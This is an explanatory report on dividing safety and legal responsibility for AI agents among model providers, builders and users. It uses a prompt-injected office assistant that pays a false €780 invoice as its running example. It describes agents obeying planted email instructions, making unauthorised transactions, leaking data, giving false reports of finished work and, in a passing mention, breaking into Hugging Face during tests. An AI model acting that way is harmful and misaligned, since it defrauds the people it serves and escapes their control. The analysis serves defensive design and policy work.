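| Monitoring | Provider for model traffic, builder for tool calls and their effects | Alerts, logs and the bank's records | Any alert that concerns the other's part of the system |
| Incident response | Provider can block an account or retrain the model; builder can stop the agent and cancel its logins | A timeline and the trajectory | The model version and trajectory in one direction, news of similar attacks in the other |

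The provider and the builder have different information when they monitor an agent. A provider may be able to detect the same malicious email in a hundred customers' trajectories, which no single builder could do. But the provider cannot tell that €780 went to the wrong account, because it doesn't have the firm's bank statement or a reason to compare it with the ledger.

Each party can also respond in different ways. Anthropic can disable its computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse, but only the firm or the bank can cancel the office assistant's bank login. The firm may also need controls that its builder never supplied. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that run autonomously, including IBM's watsonx. On some business platforms, a customer cannot stop one agent without stopping them all.

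### One change by each party

Each party could have made one change that might have saved the firm its €780.

| Party | Change | Effect on the false invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model to ask before it pays a new account | Makes the payment less likely |
| Application builder | Ship the harness with a rule that blocks accounts outside the supplier ledger | Blocks the payment, unless someone has altered the ledger |
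| Firm | Give the assistant a bank login that can pay only existing payees | Blocks the payment whatever the model and harness do |
| Office manager | Ask for a list of proposed payments first | Stops the payment if the manager notices the new account |
| Bank | Refuse payments when the payee's name does not match the account holder's | Blocks the payment, unless the stranger's account is in a similar name |

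The provider's change is the only one in the table that relies on the model's judgement, but training can still make a large difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where every task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0%, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at 6.8%. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so ordinary rates should be lower, but a firm would not want to rely on lower rates to protect its bank account.

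### Why neither can verify the agent alone

A provider tests its model without knowing which tools, permissions and tasks it will be given. This is partly true even for the provider's own products. Anthropic states that its alignment tests for Claude Opus 5 focused on the model in a variety of harnesses rather than on specific products such as Claude Code.

The number of tasks in a test can considerably change how often an agent makes mistakes. OpenAI gave dots, its personal agents, a series of related tasks in one workspace, and often changed what the agent was authorised to do without announcing the change. Dots never caused severe harm in this test, but they sometimes exceeded the task in smaller ways, such as by carrying information from one job into an unrelated one. This happened in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. A builder whose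 assistant handles a day's requests therefore cannot estimate its error rate from tests of single tasks.

The builder knows the tools and the work but cannot inspect the model's training, and may not be able to prevent the model from changing. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those it launched, so a model can change after release under the same name. On HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses assemble agents from templates, the platform automatically selects a model from OpenAI's range, so HubSpot sits between the business and the company that trained the model. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product in which neither the platform nor the business can fully inspect the other's contribution.

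The two parties might hope to combine separate measurements. Suppose the provider finds that the model writes a harmful payment call in a share $a$ of runs, and the builder finds that the harness blocks a share $b$ of harmful calls. The share of runs that end in a harmful payment would be

$$a(1-b).$$

Astra's rate was $a = 4.3\%$ when OpenAI's standard instructions about confirmation were present. A harness that blocks 95% of bad calls would reduce this to about 0.2%. This estimate is valid only if $a$ describes the firm's work rather than OpenAI's simulated workplaces, and if $b$ describes the mistakes this model makes rather than those the builder thought of. If the model's typical mistake were to overpay a known supplier by a small amount, a rule about account numbers would block none of its bad calls, and the rate would stay at 4.3%.

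Someone therefore has to test the model and harness together on the firm's kind of work. Only the builder can do this, and it needs the provider to identify the model version and give notice before changing it. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators who rely on them.

### Safeguards that stay in the provider's own products

A builder normally uses a model through an application programming interface (API), which takes text from the builder's harness and returns the model's output. The builder gets the effects of the model's training, but not all of the protections in the provider's own products.

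Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, always runs with injection probes. In coding tests, these probes cut the number of scenarios with a successful attack on Opus 5 from 13 of 40 to 4. For builders who use the API, Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends setting up a similar check themselves. The harness sends each tool result to a small model and passes it on to the agent only if the small model detects no attempt to redirect the agent.

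Agents that operate a screen are an exception. If a builder uses Anthropic's computer-use tool, Anthropic runs its own classifiers on the screenshots and steers Claude to ask the user before acting on a suspected injection. The builder can opt out. Anthropic also says more generally that Claude uses classifiers against prompt injection, so a builder should ask which of them run on its own calls.

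Providers' own products can also include instructions that a builder's application lacks by default. Claude handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. All of OpenAI's own products include a developer prompt intended to prevent deceptive behaviour, such as false reports of finished work. OpenAI left this prompt out when it tested its models for deception, so those results are closer to the behaviour a builder starts with.

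OpenAI also measured the effect of its "confirmation policy", an instruction to the model that lists the actions that need the user's approval. The harness does not enforce this policy, which is the default for users of OpenAI's products. The table gives the rates of unauthorised transactions in the simulated workplaces.

| Model | Without the confirmation instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
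| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

A builder who called one of the three older models without similar instructions would have had a far riskier agent than OpenAI's own customers had. The gap is much smaller for Astra, apparently because training now provides most of the protection. The instructions did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred at a rate of 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them.

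OpenAI says it monitors all tool use in its external deployment of Astra for signs of misaligned behaviour, which seems to include agents that other companies build. Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run, is a feature of Codex, so builders who don't use Codex need an equivalent in their own harness.

### What providers ask of builders

Anthropic expects its customers to protect their data with access permissions, authentication and separation between sets of data. In its guidance on injection, it also advises builders to withhold secrets the agent does not need, run tools in sandboxes, and attack their own agent with planted documents and emails before release. After release, it advises them to keep checking the agent's outputs for signs that an injection has worked.

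Anthropic's usage policy prohibits some uses of its models and sets extra requirements for high-risk uses. Anthropic enforces the policy with classifiers and human review, but it also asks builders to throttle or ban users who repeatedly try to get around the safeguards. For the office assistant, the builder would have to notice the trainee who keeps asking for everyone's salaries.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises builders to pass data between steps in fixed formats, which leave less room for instructions in an outsider's text. It also advises them to grade records of the agent's runs, and warns that they cannot fully control what a model shares with connected tools. OpenAI lists the page under legacy interfaces, and the page recommends GPT-5, so some of the advice may be out of date.

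Part of that advice is also doubtful because it may require too many approvals. OpenAI tells builders to have users confirm every operation by an outside tool connected through the Model Context Protocol, including reads. If the mail, ledger and bank were all connected this way, paying two invoices would take at least four approvals. Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue suggests that people check less carefully as they get more requests. Requiring confirmation for payments but not for reads would probably protect the firm better.

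The providers also differ on where to put untrusted text. OpenAI advises builders to pass it through user messages, not developer messages, which carry more authority. Anthropic advises putting it only in tool results, never in plain user text, because Claude has learned to be sceptical of instructions in tool results. A builder who switched providers but kept the old harness could therefore put every incoming email in the wrong place. The builder couldn't detect this mistake from their own tools, so the provider has to explain where untrusted text belongs.

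OpenAI's practical guide for builders could also mislead a literal reader, because it divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions, and places guardrails under instructions. The €1,000 payment limit belongs in the harness rather than in the instructions.

### What companies publish

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Business workflow platforms had the highest share of missing entries (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%).

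Only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. The companies behind 25 of the agents disclosed no internal safety results, though nine agents had published capability scores. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one. HubSpot reported that an outside company had penetration-tested Breeze but disclosed neither the method nor the results.

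A missing entry in the index does not mean that a safeguard is missing. The index is based on public documents, mostly in English and Mandarin, rather than on tests of the agents. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 responded with substantive comments. The index stops at the end of 2025.

The largest providers have published more since then. OpenAI's Astra card includes an appendix on dots with results for the same model in two harnesses, and Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives attack results by kind of work, with and without safeguards. A builder can use these comparisons to estimate how much protection its own product lacks. But the cards need rereading because they can change after publication. OpenAI changed the Astra card on three days in its first month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

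Some evidence will probably never be public. OpenAI withholds part of its internal report on the safeguards for dots because attackers could use it. A provider could still tell a builder the most important facts under a confidentiality agreement, including the known failures and which safeguards were on during each test. When something goes wrong, the builder would need to send the trajectory back to the provider. The office assistant's trajectories contain the firm's mail, so the firm would have to agree and someone would have to remove personal details first. Anthropic argues that industry, standards bodies and governments can build shared infrastructure for agents, and a common format for reporting failures would be a modest start.

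### Who should do more

The case for leaving most safeguards to builders is that they know the context and control the permissions. A payroll agent and a refund agent might use the same payment tool but need opposite rules about whom it may pay, so a default written for all builders would fit each one less well. For example, although dots and Codex can run on the same model, OpenAI wrote separate confirmation instructions for dots and added dots-specific instructions to the Auto-review checker.

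Providers know far more than builders about how their models fail, and many have already built protections against those failures. A small builder may not know that OpenAI's products contain confirmation instructions, or that these instructions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules, and that nine of the 30 agents they studied had no documented guardrails. Anthropic's screenshot classifiers show that a provider can switch a safeguard on by default through an API and still let builders remove it.

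Responsibility for safeguards is better divided by the information each one requires. A probe for planted instructions requires no information about the firm, and neither does an instruction to ask before a purchase. Providers could supply both by default, though this would cause some delay and false alarms, and a builder would then have to remove them deliberately to go without them. Checking whether an account number belongs to the cleaning company requires the firm's ledger, so the builder or the firm has to supply that check.

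### When one company has both roles

OpenAI both trains the model in dots and builds the harness, so it can fix a fault in whichever is easier to change. When human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and how it asked for confirmation, OpenAI rewrote the confirmation instructions and repeated some of the tests. The dots harness also gives these instructions higher priority than the Codex harness does.

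OpenAI could also test the agent and its tools together. In each of 100 runs, dots received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks that tried to obtain private information, have mail forwarded or divert payments. The attacking model knew the confirmation instructions and the tools' input formats. No attack succeeded, nor did any of 2,638 further attempts in which the attacker revised a single email after each failure. This test is closer to the office assistant's situation than most injection tests, because many of the emails came from realistic senders and some aimed at payments. Even with no success in 100 runs, up to about 3% of such mailboxes could contain an attack that works.

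Combining the roles does not tell OpenAI which suppliers a customer has, and dots can connect to thousands of apps that other companies run. OpenAI also acknowledges that some known vulnerabilities remain, though it says exploiting them usually takes considerable preparation. When the builder and provider are separate companies, the builder has a commercial reason to ask the provider hard questions. When one company trains, builds and tests the agent, that scrutiny has to come from outside testers, and Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of their 30 agents.

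### Agents that users assemble

Suppose that instead of buying an office assistant, the firm's office manager connects its mailbox, its files and a payment tool to a general chat product. The provider wrote the harness and the suppliers wrote the tools, but the office manager chose which tools to combine and what permissions to give them, which is the application builder's job. Probably nobody has tested that combination.

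Such arrangements are easy to make, since 20 of the 30 agents in the index support the Model Context Protocol. Users can easily misjudge them, however. Staufer and colleagues point out that the same chat window can answer a question or carry out a transaction, so a user may not expect a request to have lasting effects. OpenAI warns users that false information in an email could lead the agent to find their bank statements and send them to an attacker, using the mailbox access they granted for a legitimate task.

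The office manager can limit the damage by connecting the bank through a read-only tool, or by disconnecting the payment tool when no bills are due. But few users will have heard of the Rule of Two, and the harness already has a complete list of the connected tools. When someone adds a payment tool to an agent that also reads outside mail, the provider's harness could automatically require approval for payments and show the user the reason.

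That default would also have to cover runs that start without a user. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default when a customer sets up an action, but an agent that starts automatically, for example after a database change, can act in the background without approval. If the office manager's agent started automatically when an invoice arrived, the stranger's email would both trigger the agent and contain the payment request.

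## How law and standards assign responsibility

Suppose the firm has lost its €780 to the stranger's false invoice and asks a lawyer about its legal position. The lawyer would separate three questions: who had to take precautions before the payment, who has to compensate the firm afterwards, and whether the assistant's acts bind the firm as the office manager's would. Answering one question does not settle the others. A builder that took every required precaution may still owe compensation, and a contract may bind the firm even though the assistant should never have made it.

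### Precautions under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent is typically an AI system that contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for AI systems and the rules for general-purpose models both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

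The Act uses the word "provider" for two parties. The company that trains the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the builder that sells the office assistant under its own name is the provider of an AI system. The firm that uses the assistant is a deployer.

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a model provider must document the model and its testing for the authorities and give builders enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the ways it can interact with outside software, the maximum size of its input and the origin of its training data. The list does not include attack success rates or the safeguards that run on a builder's calls. A builder could argue that this information is necessary to understand a model's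 limitations, but the text does not settle the point. Providers of open models with public weights are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

A builder that considers the model documentation it received inadequate can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the procedure. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has also been able since 2 August 2026 to demand access to a model, order corrections and fine the model's provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

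The office assistant's builder has fewer duties for now. It must not use prohibited practices such as harmful manipulation, and must follow transparency rules if the assistant deals with people or generates content. National authorities enforce these rules against most builders. The European Commission's AI Office enforces them when one company supplies both the model and the system, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office would therefore supervise OpenAI's dots, and a national authority would supervise an office assistant that another company built on OpenAI's model.

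In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the heaviest duties, which apply to high-risk systems, because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against model providers, and transparency rules for AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August |
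| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the new duties take effect for it, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Builders often replace models and tools, so they will need to know whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

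### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

Screening job applicants is one of the listed high-risk uses, but paying invoices is not. Suppose that in 2028 the office manager starts using the assistant to rank the applicants whose letters are in the mailbox. The firm could then take on the duties of the system's provider, because the European Commission's *Article 25* assigns them to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The same rule applies to a builder that adapts a general-purpose agent for recruitment. A company also takes on these duties if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

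The original provider must then help the new one, and the July amendments specify technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This is much closer to what a builder needs than Annex XII is, but the original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

A vague disclaimer may not keep a system out of the high-risk category. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports the Commission's view that a general-purpose system may count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses. The assistant's builder would do better to rule out recruitment by name than to prohibit "all high-risk uses" in its terms. Its advertising should match that exclusion.

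The provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model, tools or components must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will receive. Breaching this duty, or the duty to help a new provider, can now lead to a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt. The exemption probably covers many of the servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol.

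The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities.

These roles do not fit every agent. CERRE, a Brussels research centre, finds in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are far more complex than those in the Act. On HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, the platform chooses the model and the customer assembles the agent, so either might be the provider of a system used for recruitment. Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should move towards the layer that coordinates agents and tools, where interactions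 create risks that no single component has.

### Compensation under the EU's new product rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate people for damage from defective products, even if no one proves the manufacturer was careless. The new version, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product. Following a correction published in May, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The old directive still covers earlier products.

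The firm cannot use it to recover its €780, because only natural persons can claim. They can claim only for death or injury, damage to property, or loss of data. The rules exclude property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. A self-employed office manager could not recover a payment to the wrong account either, because misdirected money is not one of these kinds of damage.

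A consumer could have a claim if an agent they bought in 2027 followed instructions hidden in a stranger's email and deleted the consumer's family photographs.

- The owner can claim from the builder as manufacturer of the agent. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the owner can also claim from the model provider as manufacturer of a component. A model that runs on the provider's servers probably qualifies, because the definition includes digital services that a product needs in order to work.
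- The stranger's part in the loss does not reduce what either company owes the owner, although the owner's own fault may.
- Neither company can use its terms of service to exclude liability to the owner.
- If the owner presents a plausible case, the court can order the companies to disclose evidence, such as the trajectory. A company that fails to disclose it faces a presumption that its product was defective.

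The owner must still prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than a person is entitled to expect. Courts will have to decide how that test applies to an agent that resists nearly all injections. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to prove for prompt injection, which researchers have described publicly for years. A model provider has a better defence if the fault was in the builder's design, for example because the builder let the agent delete files it only needed to read.

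An update after the starting date can make it unclear whether the old or new rules apply. If a builder first sells an agent in October 2026 and replaces its model in 2027, a court might treat the result as the old product or as a new one. Contract claims and national negligence rules continue to apply alongside the directive, and the firm would have to rely on those to seek its €780.

### Compensation in the United States

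Congress has passed no general liability law for AI agents, so state law mostly decides who pays, usually on the basis of negligence. The California Legislature's *AB 316* summarises the state's rule, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. A claimant must also show that the carelessness caused the loss.

American judges sometimes explain ordinary care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

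$$B < pL,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $p$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose that checking account numbers against the ledger costs the builder €10 per customer each year, and that without the check one customer in twenty loses €780. The expected loss is €39, so the builder should have included the check. Courts rarely have such figures, but the comparison explains why a cheap rule in the harness could matter more in a lawsuit than a costly improvement to the model.

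Product liability is less certain. It developed around physical goods, and courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product. Most states also have some form of economic loss rule, under which a buyer whose only loss is financial must usually sue in contract. This rule could defeat the firm's product liability claims and perhaps its negligence claims.

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets them dispute causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It covers the model provider, the builder and the firm. If the assistant sent the cleaning company's bank details to a stranger, the firm could not defend itself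 by arguing that the assistant acted autonomously, but it could argue that the builder was at fault.

### Contracts that an agent makes

Whether an agent's act binds its user matters most when the other party is honest. In an earlier example, an invoice agent renewed a document-signing subscription without authorisation, and the supplier will expect its fee.

American law had rules for contracts formed by software before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. Under the federal E-Sign Act of 2000, a court cannot reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The 1999 drafters had ordinary automated programs in mind, but in their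 commentary they anticipated software that acts autonomously and left courts free to extend the definition of "electronic agent" to it.

It is hard to decide whether a renewal made by a program legally counts as the firm's own act. If an employee with the firm's login had renewed the subscription, the firm would probably owe the fee, because it had made the employee appear entitled to act for it. A program is not a person, so it cannot legally be an agent, though a court might reason by analogy with the employee. The supplier would have a strong case if it had received an ordinary renewal from the firm's usual account, but a weak one if it had planted text on its website to make agents renew, since someone who causes a mistake can seldom profit from it.

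In the European Union, national contract law decides most of these disputes. Hacker and Holweg would also use existing contract law to decide whether an agent's acts are valid, without giving agents a special legal status.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

When an agent logs in to a website, the user may consent while the website's owner objects. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity its AI products were not authorised to use the store, and that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent law.

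In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's accounts. The judge held that Amazon had probably not authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

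The court relied on how the assistant works. According to the passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions for navigating the site. It also needs the user's direction. EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in the case, welcomed the conclusion that users operate the tool.

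The ruling is narrower than that summary suggests. It concerned a temporary order, and the case continues. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity acted without authorisation, and did not rule out that a developer could control an agent closely enough to have accessed a website itself. The facts would differ for an agent that runs on its own cloud computer, as each of OpenAI's dots does, because the company's machine contacts the website. They would also differ for the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests, because OpenAI started them and no customer directed them, although the hacking statute also requires intent.

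### Standards for agents

Technical standards can make vague legal duties, such as ordinary care, more specific, though few such standards exist for agents. An American court may treat a recognised standard as evidence of what a careful builder would do. A company that complies with a harmonised European standard is presumed to have met the legal duties the standard covers.

NIST, the US government's standards agency, has started to work on standards for AI agents through its centre CAISI. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the aim that agents should act securely for their users and work with one another's systems. Around the launch in early 2026, NIST issued a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove their authorisation. Both invited comments and imposed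 no requirements.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* is mostly a programme of work, including meetings with industry, studies of where standards are missing, and support for open protocols. NIST does not regulate companies, so any resulting standard will be voluntary unless a law, contract or court gives it force. There is no settled NIST standard for agents yet, so a builder cannot cite one to defend its payment checks.

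### The false invoice under both systems

The table assumes that the builder and the model provider are separate companies and that the firm has a contract only with the builder.

| | European Union | United States, under Californian law |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions | The model provider owed the builder documentation, but no high-risk duties applied | The companies may have owed ordinary care. Unsettled: what that requires of an agent's builder |
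| Claim against the builder | Contract, or national rules on carelessness. Unsettled: whether omitting an account check was careless | Contract, and perhaps negligence. The builder cannot plead that the assistant acted autonomously |
| Claim against the model provider | Only national rules on carelessness. Unsettled, and probably difficult | Negligence or product liability. Unsettled, because the loss was purely financial |
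| Effect on the firm | No debt to the stranger. Unsettled: whether the firm consented to the payment by giving the assistant its login, which affects any refund from the bank | No debt to the stranger. The bank can usually treat the payment as the firm's if it followed an agreed, reasonable security procedure |

The stranger owes the money back under either system. If nobody can find the stranger, the firm's best claim is probably under its contract with the builder. That claim depends largely on whether the builder promised any checks and whether the contract caps what the builder must pay.

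The firm's own conduct also counts, because the firm gave the assistant a bank login without adopting a payment policy. If a California court allowed a negligence claim and assigned 40% of the fault to the firm, the firm would recover €468 instead of €780.

### Who should be liable

Those who want model providers to be liable argue that providers know the most about their models' failures and can correct them for every customer at once. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposes strict liability for developers of the most capable models, so that they would pay for harm even without proof that they were careless. In *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), the institute argues that this would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release.

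The objection to holding the model provider liable is that it cannot see the supplier ledger or restrict what the bank login allows. If the provider paid for every false invoice, builders would have less reason to add the check that would have blocked this one, and the provider might forbid payments entirely. That supports liability for the builder, which chose the tools and wrote the harness. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) reports on a federal bill that would move partway toward this by shielding model developers from certain claims if they disclose how they trained and specified their models. But builders cannot inspect a model's training, and a small builder may go bankrupt before its customers recover anything.

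Other proposals divide liability. In *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), the Future of Life Institute proposes letting courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each one's share based on its contribution to the harm. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems. If the developer were insolvent or out of reach, a deployer might be liable in its place and could then seek repayment, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a separate discussion draft that would place a duty of care on both developers and deployers.

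Joint liability mainly helps the victim. Suppose a court awards €1,000 and attributes 70% of the harm to the builder and 30% to the model provider. The victim can collect the full amount from the model provider, which can then claim €700 from the builder. If the builder has no money, the model provider bears the €700 loss instead of the victim. The EU directive applies this rule to the damage it covers.

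Dividing the final cost by control is the most defensible of these approaches, because each company then pays according to the precautions it could have taken. It is also the hardest to apply, since a court must work out whether a better model or a better harness would have prevented the loss. To do so, the court needs the trajectory, the model version and the permissions in force at the time, and investigating a €780 loss could easily cost more than the claim. Under joint liability, the victim can at least be paid before each company's share is settled.

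Contracts can override how the law divides liability between companies. A large model provider could require a small builder to reimburse it for every claim, whatever the cause. Both Future of Life Institute proposals would void such terms, and the AI LEAD Act would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability to deployers. The EU directive prevents companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to an injured person, but it mostly leaves the split of compensation between companies to national law.
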